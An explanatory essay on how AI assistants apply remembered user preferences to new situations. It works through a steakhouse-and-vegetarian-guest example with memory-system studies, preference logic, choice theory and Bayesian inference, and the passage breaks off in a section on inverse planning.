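# Inferring what a user actually wants: how AI assistants interpret preferences in context

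## The problem: a preference from one situation, a decision in another

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Gemini store information about their users and draw on it when they answer questions or carry out tasks. Much of this information concerns preferences. A stated preference is something a user has said they like, dislike or want, and a revealed preference is one the assistant infers from the user's choices. Both kinds come from one situation, but the assistant has to apply them in another, where the user may want something different. Interpreting a preference in context means working out what the user wants now from what they said or did before.

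Suppose a client has chosen the same steakhouse for three working lunches and has said, "I like that place." The client now asks the assistant to book a dinner across town with a vegetarian guest. The client's words and past choices both favor the steakhouse, but booking it would probably be a mistake. It is less obvious what kind of mistake it would be, and an assistant that cannot tell is likely to get the next booking wrong too.

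### Why the steakhouse may not settle the booking

The client may have liked the steakhouse only for working lunches, perhaps because it is two minutes from the office and quick with the bill. The phrase "that place" doesn't mention steak. If so, the preference is still true, and the client will want the steakhouse again at the next working lunch, but it has no bearing on a dinner. Applicability is whether a preference that is still true of the user should guide the answer in this situation. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) puts this question to language models. The situation means the circumstances of the current request, such as the occasion, the time, the budget, the user's role and the other people the decision affects.

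Google's *Building Personal Intelligence* (Venkatachary, 2026) describes a feature that lets Gemini draw on a user's email, photos and past searches, and lists the feature's known failings. One is "tunnel vision", a tendency to apply a preference where it doesn't belong. For example, a user who likes coffee shops and asks for help planning a trip to Australia may get an itinerary built around coffee shops.

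Alternatively, the preference applies but something else outweighs it. The client may enjoy a steak as much in the evening as at noon and still not want to sit in traffic for forty minutes to get one. A person's all-things-considered preference is what they prefer after weighing every relevant consideration, and liking the restaurant is only one of those considerations.

The client may also have changed since the last lunch. They may have tired of the restaurant, or a doctor may have advised them to eat less red meat. According to Venkatachary, Gemini may suggest an anniversary dinner with a partner the user is no longer with, or recommend a steakhouse a week after the user told it that they don't usually eat steak. The steakhouse case is more awkward because the user had already corrected Gemini.

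Even if the steakhouse suits the client perfectly, it might offer a vegetarian guest only side dishes. By convention a host picks somewhere the guest can eat, but the client may never have said so, since few people think to. Other people can also distort the record. The three lunches, for example, may reflect a colleague's taste. Venkatachary notes that Gemini might conclude that a user likes heavy metal because they bought heavy metal tickets for a brother's birthday. Google's *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* concedes that hundreds of photos from a golf course need not mean a love of golf.

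More than one of these reasons can apply at once, and the guest's diet could be counted as another consideration that outweighs a steak. It is still useful to distinguish the reasons, because each requires different information to settle. If the assistant asks, "Do you still like the steakhouse?", an honest yes rules out a change of taste but doesn't help decide where to have this dinner.

### Setting aside, overriding and the opposite error

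An assistant sets a preference aside when it leaves the preference out of a decision because it does not apply in this situation. It overrides a preference that does apply when something else matters more. The client might end up in the same Italian restaurant either way. But if the client only ever wanted a convenient lunch, the assistant can ignore steak. If the client does want steak and the guest's diet matters more, a restaurant with a good steak and proper vegetarian dishes is better than one with only the vegetarian dishes. If the guest cancels, the preference for steak should guide the choice again. If the client's taste has changed, the assistant should correct its notes instead of setting aside or overriding the old preference.

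Feng, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?*, gave models three ways to treat a remembered preference: ignore it, let it support the answer, or let it dominate. "Support" fits the restaurant that serves both kinds of food. "Ignore" fits a preference that the assistant sets aside, but also one that is completely overridden, so a model could pick the right option for the wrong reason.

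The error discussed so far is over-personalization, which is using a remembered preference or fact where it does not belong. The opposite error, under-personalization, is failing to use one that should have shaped the answer. Suppose the client mentioned a nut allergy while arranging one of the lunches. The allergy came up in the same setting as the steakhouse preference, but it still applies at the dinner regardless of what the guest wants, and hardly anything could outweigh it. A rule to ignore lunchtime remarks at dinner, or simply to use memory less, would therefore prevent over-personalization but make the assistant overlook the allergy, which is a worse error.

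### Tastes, standing instructions and requests

"I like that place" expresses a taste, which the client mentioned without asking for anything. "Always book the steakhouse for my working lunches" would be a standing instruction, a rule for future requests, in this case limited to working lunches. "Find us a table across town, one of us is vegetarian" is a request made now. The assistant should take a taste into account, but it should follow a standing instruction within its limits until the user withdraws it or asks for something that conflicts with it. The allergy doesn't fit neatly into any of these categories. It is a fact about the client, not an instruction, and treating it as a taste would be dangerous.

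OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a 2026 account of ChatGPT's memory, divides preferences differently, into instructions about how to respond, "personal preferences or constraints" such as being vegetarian, and implicit preferences, such as the interest in local options that follows from living near San Francisco. A liking for steak and a vegetarian diet would fall into the same group, although a user can skip steak for an evening but usually can't set aside a vegetarian diet.

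Standing instructions have had a test of their own since 2023. Moghe, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting User Requests in the Context of Natural Language Standing Instructions*, placed a user's instructions in the model's prompt beside the request, so that "I'm hungry" plus an earlier preference for Persian food would lead to a search for Persian restaurants. They split the task into selecting and interpreting:

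z ~ p(· | x, u)  
y ~ p(· | x, z, s)

Here u is the full list of the user's instructions, and x is the conversation, ending with the current request. The model first selects z, the instructions relevant to x. It then uses x, z and a list s of available commands to produce y, the commands to a booking or search service. On average, a user had about ten instructions, of which about two were relevant to a given dialogue. In some dialogues, none were. In others, an instruction conflicted with the current request, and the correct answer followed the request.

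The best method got the commands exactly right 46% of the time. Models have improved a great deal since, so that figure is mostly of historical interest, but a limit in the study's design still matters. Moghe and colleagues drew the irrelevant instructions from unrelated domains, such as a flight preference in a restaurant dialogue, and a model could discard those by topic. The steakhouse and the dinner share a topic, so matching instructions to requests by subject would bring up the steakhouse every time the client wanted to eat.

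### How a preference reaches the model

The language model inside an assistant does not ordinarily change when a user mentions a restaurant. What it has to go on about the client arrives as text beside the new request. Memory, in this sense, means stored notes about the user that the surrounding software supplies to the model. The details differ between products, but the process runs roughly like this:

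1. The assistant gathers material. For ChatGPT, OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists past chats, saved memories, files, connected apps such as Gmail, and custom instructions, which are guidance that the user writes directly.
2. Software condenses some of the material into notes or a running summary.
3. When a new request comes in, the system looks for stored items that seem relevant to it.
4. It adds those items to the prompt, and the model writes its answer from the notes and the request together.

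Condensing chats into notes is the step that has changed most. When ChatGPT's memory launched in April 2024, it wrote a note only on a strong cue, such as a user asking it to remember a trip to Singapore in July. A year later OpenAI added a background process that goes through past chats and writes notes without being asked. The 2026 version also updates notes as time passes, so that "going to Singapore" becomes "went to Singapore". This works for changes that follow from a date, but not for a client who has stopped liking steak and hasn't mentioned it.

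An assistant can therefore apply a passing remark to a later decision. OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* gives the example of a user who once said they like Thai food and later asks what to have for lunch. ChatGPT may take the old remark into account. Assistants may also use past choices. Venkatachary explains that Gemini, asked for restaurants near a hotel, may look up past reservations "to understand what you love". Such a search would find three confirmations from a steakhouse, but not the reasons for going there unless the client had written them down.

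A user's email and photos often exceed what the model can read at once by orders of magnitude, so some selection is unavoidable. But much of that selection happens before the model has seen the note and the request together. *Keep It InMind* (Li, Du et al., 2026) describes a system that correctly stated a user's tree-nut allergy when asked, then answered a request for macarons with a recipe based on almond flour. The retrieval software looks for notes that resemble the request, and a note about tree nuts does not resemble a request for macarons. On 125 such tasks, the model answered 84.0% correctly when given the relevant fact. Six memory systems that had to find the fact first answered at most 14.4% correctly, though some could produce nearly every fact when asked for it directly.

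Li and colleagues deliberately selected hard cases, discarding 700 of their 1,000 candidate tasks because the fact and the request looked too similar, so 14.4% is not an estimate of how often assistants fail in ordinary use. It does show that the fault was in retrieval rather than in the model's knowledge of baking. Keeping a profile of the user permanently in view raised the score to 68.8%. In the client dinner example, that remedy might have a drawback, because a profile that always shows the allergy could always show the steakhouse as well.

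An assistant can also lose a fact earlier. In *Will My Assistant Remember My Allergy?*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied assistants that run on the user's own device, where memory is limited and the software must discard much of its working record of the conversation. They wrote 100 conversations in which a user mentions a fact such as a drug allergy in passing, among reminders and shopping lists. The model recalled these facts 97% of the time with the whole record, but only 0–1% of the time with a fifth of it. Some of the same discarding methods had scored above 80% when the final question was available to guide what they kept, but a real assistant has to choose what to keep before the question is asked. Similarly, the software writes its note about the steakhouse before the user has planned the dinner that will determine whether the note applies.

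In 99% of its failures, the model that Zhu and colleagues tested asked the user to supply the missing fact again, which is tiresome for the user but fairly safe. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) introduces *MemPABench*, a test that covers preferences about how an assistant behaves. In this test, the assistant also has to apply a preference only in its proper context and revise it after a change. None of the combinations of four memory systems and four language models did so reliably.

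### When the assistant books the table

When an assistant only gives answers, the client can catch the error. The client reads "steakhouse", thinks of the guest and asks for something else. An assistant that makes the booking itself may remove that check or delay it until the confirmation arrives.

Ordinary consumer software now does this. ChatGPT books tables through OpenTable, Resy and Yelp but cannot change or cancel them, and a user who doesn't turn up may have to pay a fee (Komando, 2026, *ChatGPT can book restaurant reservations for you*). Google's Gemini Tasks, which phones businesses and makes purchases, became free in six countries on November 17, 2026, and Simons (2026), in *Gemini Tasks is now going global, but Europe has to wait*, reported its extension to 184 more markets on December 3. According to Newsroom America's *Google's Gemini Can Now Book Appointments, Pay Bills and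 Order Groceries* (2026), Gemini Tasks draws on the user's emails, calendar and payment cards, and the user can set a hard spending cap. Software can check a price against a cap without interpreting what the user meant, but it has no such number to check for a request like "somewhere my guest will be comfortable".

Komando's suggested prompt avoids the difficulty by having the user state the number of diners, the price per head, and that one of them is vegan and needs a real main course. This leaves the assistant little to infer, but the user does much of the work the assistant was supposed to save. A wrong inference also affects other people. The guest goes hungry, and the restaurant may lose a table to a booking that nobody wanted. British restaurants already report trouble managing automated reservation requests, according to Business Quarter's *AI agents complicate restaurant booking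 operations* (2026).

Several kinds of evidence bear on how well assistants handle cases like this, and they answer different questions. Theory can clarify what an assistant has reason to infer from a remark or a choice, and when it may depart from the user's words, but not what any model actually does. Experiments that change only the situation, keeping the preference and the request fixed, test whether a model can judge when a preference applies, though researchers invent the situations. Long simulated histories test whether a model can work out the preference in the first place, which is harder. Studies of a model's internals may show whether a model that books a steakhouse has registered that a guest is vegetarian. Trials of remedies can measure whether a new prompt or memory design helps, and how often it causes the assistant to overlook an allergy. Evidence about what users themselves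 want, and what goes wrong outside the laboratory, has to come from users and deployed products, where causes are much harder to separate.

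## What a stated preference says and leaves unsaid

### Other things being equal

The philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright gave the classic account of what people mean when they state a preference in *The Logic of Preference* (1963). On his account, people state preferences ceteris paribus, or "other things being equal". Someone who says "I prefer the steakhouse to the Italian place" is comparing a situation that has the steakhouse and not the Italian place with one that has the Italian place and not the steakhouse, with everything else the same. They do not mean that they would pick the steakhouse at any price, at any distance and in any company.

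Let z stand for everything else about the meal, including the price, the journey, the hour and the guest. Then the client prefers A to B, other things being equal, if

(A, z) ≻ (B, z) for every z

where ≻ means "is better, in this person's view, than". The same z appears on both sides, so the definition covers only comparisons in which nothing else changes. A steakhouse forty minutes away and an Italian restaurant five minutes away do not make such a pair. The client can book the Italian restaurant and still truthfully prefer the steakhouse, and an assistant that took the booking as a change of taste would be wrong.

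The words "for every z" create the opposite problem by making a stated preference cover too much. If z includes a vegetarian guest who is coming to dinner whichever restaurant the client picks, then under the definition the client still prefers the steakhouse. Most people who say they prefer a steakhouse would be surprised to learn that their statement covers this case.

A defender of the definition can reply that other things are not equal here, because the guest eats well at one restaurant and badly at the other. That seems right, but the meaning of every stated preference then depends on what counts as "other things", which speakers don't specify. A looser reading, "other things being normal", limits the preference to the sort of occasion the speaker had in mind. This is probably closer to how people talk, but the assistant also has to know what was normal for this client, which a stored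 note that reads "likes the steakhouse" doesn't record.

The client's actual words were even vaguer. The client said "I like that place" without comparing it to anything, which could mean that the steakhouse is better than every other restaurant in the city or just better than a sandwich at the desk.

### Preferences with conditions attached

One repair is to write the condition into the preference. Craig Boutilier and colleagues (2004) developed a formal way of doing this, the conditional preference network or CP-net. It consists of:

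- variables, which are the features of an outcome, such as the guest, the restaurant and the journey;
- arrows, which run to a variable from each of its "parents", the variables that affect how the person ranks its values;
- a table for each variable, which ranks its values separately for every combination of its parents' values.

Each row of a table is a ceteris paribus preference that applies only for that row's parent values. If the row for parent values u ranks x above x′, then (u, x, z) ≻ (u, x′, z) for every assignment z to the remaining variables. The guest is now part of the condition instead of one of the "other things" held equal.

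For the client dinner, suppose an arrow runs from the guest to the restaurant, and the restaurant's table looks like this:

| Guest | The client's ranking of restaurants |
|---|---|
| Eats meat | Steakhouse ≻ Italian ≻ vegetarian café |
| Vegetarian | Italian ≻ vegetarian café ≻ steakhouse |

Suppose also that the client prefers a short journey to a long one, whoever is coming. To find the best booking, the assistant starts with what the request fixes, here the guest, then follows the arrows and takes the top value in whichever row applies. A vegetarian guest leads to the Italian restaurant and a short journey. If a colleague who eats meat takes the guest's place, the same net leads to the steakhouse. The client's preferences haven't changed, since both rows were true of the client all along.

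Longer chains work the same way. Goldsmith, Mattei and Sloan (2014), in *Who is Watching You Eat?*, draw a CP-net for a restaurant regular who comes with either his wife or his mistress. His companion affects where he sits and how much he spends, which affect what he drinks, which affects what he eats. The arrows lead to liquor, steak and dessert in the dining room when he is with his wife, and to beer, an appetizer and a burger at the bar when he is with his mistress.

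A CP-net can also compare two bookings when neither is the best available. It does this by changing one variable at a time and checking that each change is an improvement according to that variable's table. With the vegetarian guest, a distant Italian restaurant is better than a distant steakhouse, and a nearby Italian restaurant is better still, so the nearby Italian restaurant ranks above the distant steakhouse. But the net does not rank a distant Italian restaurant against a nearby steakhouse, because one has the better restaurant and the other the better journey. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, count this as a strength, because people's preferences are often incomplete and a single numerical score would hide the gap. The client, for example, may never have considered how much farther they would travel for a restaurant that suits the guest.

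The assistant still has to book something. Goldsmith and colleagues describe an alternative, penalty logic, that always produces an answer. Each wish gets a weight, an option's penalty is the total weight of the wishes it fails, and the option with the smallest penalty wins. Suppose the client's wishes are that a vegetarian guest gets a proper main course (10), that the menu includes steak (4) and that the journey is short (3). A nearby steakhouse has a penalty of 10. A distant Italian restaurant without steak has a penalty of 7, so it beats the steakhouse, but a nearby restaurant that serves both kinds of food has no penalty and beats them both. The wish for steak still counts when it is outweighed, so this is a model of overriding a preference. If the guest cancels, the first wish no longer adds a penalty, and the nearby steakhouse's total drops to zero. The drawback is that somebody has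 to supply the weights, because clients don't express their wishes in numbers.

Neither method shows the assistant where the contents come from. If the client ate the three lunches alone or with colleagues who eat meat, the lunches are evidence only about the top entry in the table's first row. The assistant then has to fill in the second row from general knowledge of how hosts behave, or by asking.

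CP-nets also assume that a person's preferences don't change. Goldsmith and colleagues point out that a plain CP-net without circular arrows has exactly one best meal when everything is on the menu. A good waiter, however, may know that a regular will order any one of three dishes. The researchers suggest attaching probabilities to the rows. In their example, a man drinking beer ranks the burger first 60% of the time and steak or fish first otherwise. That would give an assistant a reason to offer a choice rather than make the booking.

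### When the options on offer change the choice

The economist Amartya Sen argued in *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993) that what a choice means can also depend on which options are available. For example, a dinner guest might take an apple from a fruit bowl when two are left but take nothing when only one is left, because it would be rude to take the last one.

A guest takes an apple when two are offered, but takes nothing when only that apple is offered. This violates a basic rule in the economic theory of choice, one form of the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Under this rule, a person who chooses an option from a menu should still choose it when other options are removed. The guest's choices are rational, though, because taking an apple is greedy only when it is the last one.

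In another of Sen's cases, someone accepts a slight acquaintance's invitation to tea. If the acquaintance had offered a choice of tea or cocaine, the guest would have gone home. The tea would be the same, but the guest would have learned something about the host from the offer of cocaine.

Describing the options more fully can restore consistency, because "an apple" and "the last apple" then count as different options. But an observer who sees only the choices can't tell which description the person had in mind, and with enough freedom to redescribe the options, any pattern of choices can be made consistent. Sen concluded that choices alone cannot show whether someone is being consistent. The observer also has to know something about the person's aims or the norms they follow.

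An assistant can therefore infer less from the record of the three lunches than it might seem, because a confirmation email shows what the client booked but not what they turned down. If the only other place within two minutes of the office was a sandwich bar, three bookings at the steakhouse are weak evidence that the client likes steak.

Menus may also shift how much a person cares about each feature. *Learning Interpretable Feature Context Effects in Discrete Choice* (2020) illustrates this with a toy restaurant example. A diner starts with weights of −1 on price, 1 on speed of service and 1 on the wine selection, and tends to choose restaurants that score well on the weighted total. The model then adds an adjustment that depends on the set of restaurants on offer:

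weights = θ + F(C)

Here θ is the diner's usual list of weights, C is the set of options and F(C) is the shift in those weights that the set produces. Speed gets more weight when every option is cheap, and wine gets more weight when every option is expensive. With one expensive option and one cheap one, the shifts cancel and the usual weights apply. If people choose like this, an assistant that learned from cheap lunches how much the client values speed would overestimate it when choosing among expensive restaurants, even with no guest to consider.

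### Preferences that form during the choice

The psychologist Paul Slovic argues in *The Construction of Preference* that people often construct a preference when asked about it, rather than reporting one they already had. The main evidence is that people give different answers to questions that should be equivalent.

The best-known case involves two bets of similar average value, one with a high chance of a small win and the other with a low chance of a large win. When asked to choose, many people take the safer bet, but when asked to price each bet, many of the same people put the higher price on the riskier one. A person with a settled ranking should rank the bets the same way both times. In their later book *The Construction of Preference*, Lichtenstein and Slovic trace the idea that people construct their preferences to these reversals.

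Making a decision can change people's tastes too. *Construction of Preferences by Constraint Satisfaction* reports experiments in which participants chose between two job offers and rated the jobs' attributes before, during and after choosing. As they moved toward a decision, their ratings rose for the attributes of the offer they eventually chose and fell for those of the other. One attribute that decisively favored an offer was enough to cause this shift, but it also occurred without one.

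An assistant should therefore be careful with reasons that a user gives after a choice. Suppose the client picked the steakhouse because it was close, and said afterwards that they liked the food. They could be sincere and still like the food partly because they had chosen the restaurant. The stored note about food would then look like independent evidence of why the client made the three bookings, even though the bookings helped produce the preference it records.

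People still have some stable preferences. Someone with a nut allergy, for example, already wants to avoid nuts before the waiter arrives. People are presumably most likely to construct a preference on the spot when they have had little reason to work one out beforehand, as may well be true of a first dinner with a new guest.

### How much the menu matters in everyday choices

Much of the evidence that menus alter preferences comes from experiments in which researchers describe options as pairs of numbers. The most famous result is the attraction effect, in which adding an inferior option makes people more likely to choose the option it resembles. Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014), in *The Limits of Attraction*, ran 19 studies with more realistic options, such as drinks that people could taste, and found the effect in none of them. In one study, adding a watered-down grape drink reduced the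 share choosing the normal grape drink from 53% to 39%, though the drop was of borderline statistical significance.

Frederick and colleagues then kept the options the same and changed how they were presented. In one experiment, people chose between a safe gamble and a risky one, with or without a slightly worse version of the risky one. When the chances of winning appeared as percentages, adding the worse version raised the share choosing the original risky gamble from 14% to 28%. When the chances appeared as the shaded part of a wheel, the share was 24% without the worse version and 26% with it. Frederick and colleagues conclude that the effect has little practical importance. It may matter more for assistants, because a shortlist with each restaurant's star rating and price per head is more like the numerical version than a walk down a street of restaurants is.

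Menus may still influence people's choices even if one effect fails to appear. Trueblood, Holmes and Hayes (2023) make this point in *Contextual Sensitivity in Naturalistic Multi-alternative Choice* and propose testing more broadly whether the value a person puts on one option depends in any way on the others. They later ran such a test, and its result is the best evidence against the idea that people's preferences change with the menu.

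Models that ignored the other options predicted people's choices as well as models that took them into account. This result appears in Schwartzstein (2025), *Discussion of “Leveraging Cognitive-inspired Machine Learning to Understand Multi-attribute Preference Construction”*, slides by an economist who discussed the study at a workshop in Chicago. The slides quote the study's abstract, which describes preferences as "largely insensitive to the context created by the choice set". *Information integration in decision making*, a MathPsych conference listing, names Trueblood, Holmes and Hayes as the study's authors. An abstract in MathPsych's *Machine Learning* (2025) evidently describes the same experiment.

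In that experiment, 1,000 people each made 100 choices, every time picking one of three images of activities. An image-recognition network converted each picture into a list of attributes that a person could interpret. The researchers then built a family of neural networks, each embodying a different hypothesis about how people choose, and fitted them to the choices of the whole group and of individuals. The comparison that matters here was between two forms:

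U(x | S) = U(x)  
U(x | S) = Σⱼ wⱼ(x, S) · uⱼ(x)

U(x | S) is the value of option x when the available options are S. In the first form, this value doesn't depend on S. In the second, x has several attributes, uⱼ(x) is the value of attribute j, and the weight wⱼ on that attribute can change with S. The second form is more flexible, so it should have predicted better if the other two pictures had mattered much.

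This counts against the toy restaurant model as a description of everyday choice, but it helps anyone trying to learn preferences from behavior. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that the model of human choice AI researchers use most often already assumes that adding a third option doesn't change the relative odds of choosing the other two. If that is roughly true, a record of past bookings is useful even without a list of the places the client turned down.

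The result is compatible with the idea that the guest matters, because the "context" in this study is the other two pictures. Participants weren't choosing for a vegetarian on one trial and for themselves on the next. Schwartzstein's own readings of the result also allow the situation to matter. He adds a term k for cues such as how someone describes or presents the options. In one reading, the menu stops mattering outside the laboratory, perhaps because laboratory menus are artificial or the stakes are low, but the weights still depend on k. In the other, the cues affect how people approach the problem, and the menu may matter under some presentations and not others. The study also has little bearing on Sen's apple, which depends on manners, because manners don't affect a choice between photographs.

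Restaurant choices provide evidence on the other side. In *Context-dependent choice and evaluation in real-world consumer behavior*, Otto, Devine and colleagues (2022) analyzed 53,118 restaurant choices inferred from Yelp reviews, comparing each restaurant with others of the same category in the same neighborhood. People chose the top-rated restaurant less often when the neighborhood's average rating was higher. They also looked for this pattern in 565,661 Yelp check-ins and 1.6 million orders from the delivery service Deliveroo.

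That pattern is weaker evidence than its scale suggests, because good rivals would draw customers away from the top-rated restaurant even if nobody's opinion of it had changed. Otto and colleagues also had to guess which restaurants each person had considered. Their finding about ratings is harder to dismiss. The stars people gave a restaurant after eating there varied with the ratings of nearby places they hadn't chosen, and a laboratory follow-up with hypothetical restaurants gave similar results. The alternatives therefore seem likely to have some influence, but probably not enough to explain why a client who likes a steakhouse should book somewhere else. The occasion and the guest are more plausible reasons.

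### The reasons behind a choice

The philosophers Franz Dietrich and Christian List offer a way to describe how an occasion does its work. In *Reason-Based Choice and Context-Dependence* (2016), they explain a choice by the properties of the options that motivate the person in that context. Let P(x, K) be the properties of option x in context K, and let M(K) be the properties that motivate the person there. Then the person finds x at least as good as y in context K exactly when

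P(x, K) ∩ M(K) ≥ P(y, K) ∩ M(K)

The symbol ∩ means the properties in both sets, so each side contains only the motivating properties that the option has. The symbol ≥ represents how the person weighs one bundle of properties against another, and this weighing stays the same across contexts.

At a working lunch, the client's motivating properties might be "near the office" and "quick with the bill". The steakhouse has both, so the client chooses it. At the dinner, they might be "the guest can eat well" and "quiet enough to talk", and the steakhouse may have neither. The client's opinion of steak hasn't changed. Steak wasn't a motivating property on either occasion, so an assistant is right to leave it out of the dinner decision.

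Dietrich and List distinguish two ways in which context can affect a choice. It can change what motivates the person, as when speed stops mattering in the evening. Or the person can always care about a property that depends on context, such as being the last apple in the bowl or being somewhere the guest can eat. The client may make the same choice in both cases, but the assistant needs different information. If the client always cares about a guest's comfort, the assistant only has to find out what the guest eats. If the client's motives change in the evening, knowing the guest's diet won't be enough.

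Many sets of motivating properties could explain the three lunches. If those properties could change without limit from one context to another, the theory would fit every possible record and predict nothing. It is useful only when something restricts the candidate sets, such as the client's own explanation or a general expectation about what people want from a working lunch. Bayesian inference is a way to weigh the candidates against the evidence.

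Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude more broadly from similar material that preferences are a poor foundation for a theory of what an AI system should do, because people build them out of reasons and values. They object to the "preferentist" approach, which represents what a person values as a ranking or numerical score and has the AI maximize it. They argue that systems that learn a score from human judgments treat preferences as static, complete, and independent of context and of other people. Each of these assumptions could make the steakhouse booking a mistake.

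They also distinguish judgments of goodness-of-a-kind, which apply the standards for that kind of thing, from all-things-considered preferences. A client can sincerely call a place an excellent steakhouse without preferring to eat there tonight. A five-star review is usually the first sort of judgment, and an assistant that treats it as the second could book a top-rated steakhouse for a vegetarian.

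The same confusion can arise in training. Developers often ask people which of two replies is better, then train a model toward the replies people pick. A rater may be judging which reply is better for an assistant to give, rather than which one they would want after considering everything at stake. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues infer that such judgments express standards for the assistant's role, and that the role should be the target of alignment.

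An assistant can't tell from this distinction what the client wants tonight, but it can use the distinction to keep a better note. "Good for a working lunch" will still be right at the next working lunch, and it is less likely than "likes the steakhouse" to mislead anyone about a dinner.

### Thick models of value

If a ranking leaves out the reasons, an assistant could store them alongside it. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) proposes roughly this under the name "thick models of value". Tan Zhi-Xuan is a lead author of both papers, so the second extends the first paper's argument more than it independently confirms it. The proposal also extends well beyond personal assistants to markets, companies and democratic institutions.

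Bare rankings face two main objections. First, they mix values with everything else that affects behavior, including impulse, addiction and social pressure. Someone who puts career before relationships produces the same ranking whether they are ambitious or giving in to their family. Second, rankings leave out reasons. They can show that a person puts health above work, but not that the person wants to be healthy so they can be there for their children. That reason would matter to an assistant planning the person's week, because an exercise schedule could satisfy the ranking while taking up every evening they would have spent with their children.

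Economists and philosophers have tried to correct preferences, for example by discounting choices people make while addicted or by asking what people would want with full information. Edelman and colleagues reply that these corrections depend on judgments from outside the preferences, such as which conditions disqualify a choice and what counts as full information. Even asking about preferences takes a theory of value, since the number of possible comparisons is infinite. To find out whether a person values integrity, an interviewer has to know that it is revealing to ask about a conflict between honesty and kindness.

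Developers now commonly write values as plain text, in prompts or in documents such as OpenAI's Model Spec, and rely on the language model to interpret them. Edelman and colleagues also criticize this approach because the text doesn't specify what a value is or how values relate to one another. They argue that a slogan can therefore be mistaken for a value, and that developers have to keep revising vague principles as they fail in new settings. The stored notes in current assistants are mostly text too, so the criticism would apply to them.

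A thick model is meant to add the missing structure. Edelman and colleagues want such models to separate lasting values from passing tastes and outside pressure, represent shared norms and commitments to other people, and apply the justification for a value to situations people didn't have in mind when they stated it. One approach they cite treats a value as a policy of attention, a description of what a person looks for when making a certain kind of choice. In one of their examples, a user asks an assistant about health, and the assistant infers that the user means "vitality and joy" rather than living as long as possible.

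Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that thick models are "still mostly theoretical," with few implementations. They point to early proofs of concept and call for a research program to develop these into something robust. Until that happens, their case that rankings lose information is stronger than their case that any particular structure would recover it.

The argument against text is also weaker than the argument against rankings, because a sentence can include a reason and a ranking can't. A structured format does have a real advantage over a note, since it could require the reason, which someone writing a note may leave out. Thick models are supposed to separate tastes, such as a liking for steak, from values, so the part of the proposal that would help most with the dinner is carrying reasons into new situations. For that purpose, a thick model would have to do better than a short note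 that reads "steakhouse for working lunches, because it is close and quick".

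## Working out wants from words and choices

A note such as "steakhouse for working lunches, because it is close and quick" is useful only if somebody knows the reason. The client in the example never gave one, so the assistant has to use three bookings and the remark "I like that place" to infer what the client wanted.

### Weighing the possible reasons

Bayes' rule is the standard way to do this. The assistant lists the possible reasons, gives each a starting probability, and multiplies it by how likely the client's choices would be if that were the reason:

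P(r | c, s) ∝ P(r) · P(c₁ | r, s₁) · P(c₂ | r, s₂) · P(c₃ | r, s₃)

Here r is a reason, c₁ to c₃ are the three choices, and s₁ to s₃ are the situations in which the client made them. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so the last step is to scale the results to add up to 1.

Suppose there are only two possible reasons, that the client loves steak or that they wanted somewhere quiet nearby, and each starts with a probability of 0.5. A client who loves steak would pick the steakhouse for any given lunch with probability 0.8. A client who wanted somewhere quiet nearby would pick it with probability 0.5, because the area has other quiet restaurants. After three lunches at the steakhouse, the first reason has a weight of 0.5 × 0.8³ = 0.256 and the second has a weight of 0.5 × 0.5³ = 0.0625. Scaled to add up to 1, these become probabilities of 0.80 and 0.20.

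The situation changes how much each lunch counts. If the steakhouse was the only place open on one of the days, the client would have gone there that day whether or not they love steak, and the probability that they love steak drops to 0.72. If a colleague picked the restaurant every time, the probability stays at 0.5. The formula also treats the lunches as separate decisions. If the client decided once and then rebooked out of habit, the lunches count as only one piece of evidence, and the probability is 0.62.

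To choose a restaurant, the assistant also needs a score for each option under each reason. It then averages the scores, weighting them by the probabilities. Take two possible dinners, one with the vegetarian guest and one where the client eats alone:

| Dinner | Restaurant | Score if the client loves steak (0.80) | Score if they wanted somewhere quiet nearby (0.20) | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
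| With the vegetarian guest | Steakhouse | 4 | 2 | 3.6 |
| With the vegetarian guest | Mixed menu | 7 | 8 | 7.2 |
| Alone | Steakhouse | 9 | 4 | 8.0 |
| Alone | Quiet Italian | 6 | 8 | 6.4 |

The mixed menu is clearly the better choice for the first dinner, although the client probably loves steak. The assistant's beliefs about the client are the same for both dinners, and only the scores change. The assistant doesn't need to know whether it is setting the taste for steak aside or overriding it, because the mixed menu is the better booking either way.

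These numbers are invented, and the result depends heavily on the scores. The assistant has to know already that taking a vegetarian to a steakhouse is a bad idea, because it can't get that from Bayes' rule.

### What a question is worth

The assistant could also ask why the client chose the steakhouse. The answer wouldn't affect the plan for the dinner with the guest, because the mixed menu is the better choice under either reason.

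For the dinner alone, an answer could change the booking. Without asking, the assistant books the steakhouse and expects 8.02 points. If it asks, there is an 80% chance that it learns the client loves steak and books the steakhouse, which scores 9, and a 20% chance that it learns they wanted somewhere quiet and books the Italian place, which scores 8. That averages 8.80, so asking raises the expected score by about 0.78 points. The assistant should ask only if the interruption would lower the score by less than that.

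Asking becomes less valuable as evidence accumulates. The same question would have been worth 1.5 points before any lunches, when each reason had a probability of 0.5. The calculation also assumes that the client knows the answer and gives it honestly, which is optimistic if people often construct their reasons when asked.

A question such as whether the guest eats fish might be more useful, because the answer could matter a lot to the first dinner, while the answer to "Do you love steak?" can't affect it. An assistant that asks whenever it is unsure about the client would ask the wrong questions.

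### Inverse planning

The likelihoods of 0.8 and 0.5 came from nowhere in particular. Inverse planning derives them from a model of how people act on what they want, and then runs the model backwards. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, start from the usual rule:

P(a | s) ∝ exp(α · EU(a, s))

EU(a, s) is the expected utility of action a in state s, or how good its consequences are likely to be for the person. The number α sets how reliably people pick the better option. At zero they choose at random, and when it is large they almost never err. With two restaurants and α = 1, a person chooses the better one 80% of the time if its expected utility is about 1.4 points higher.

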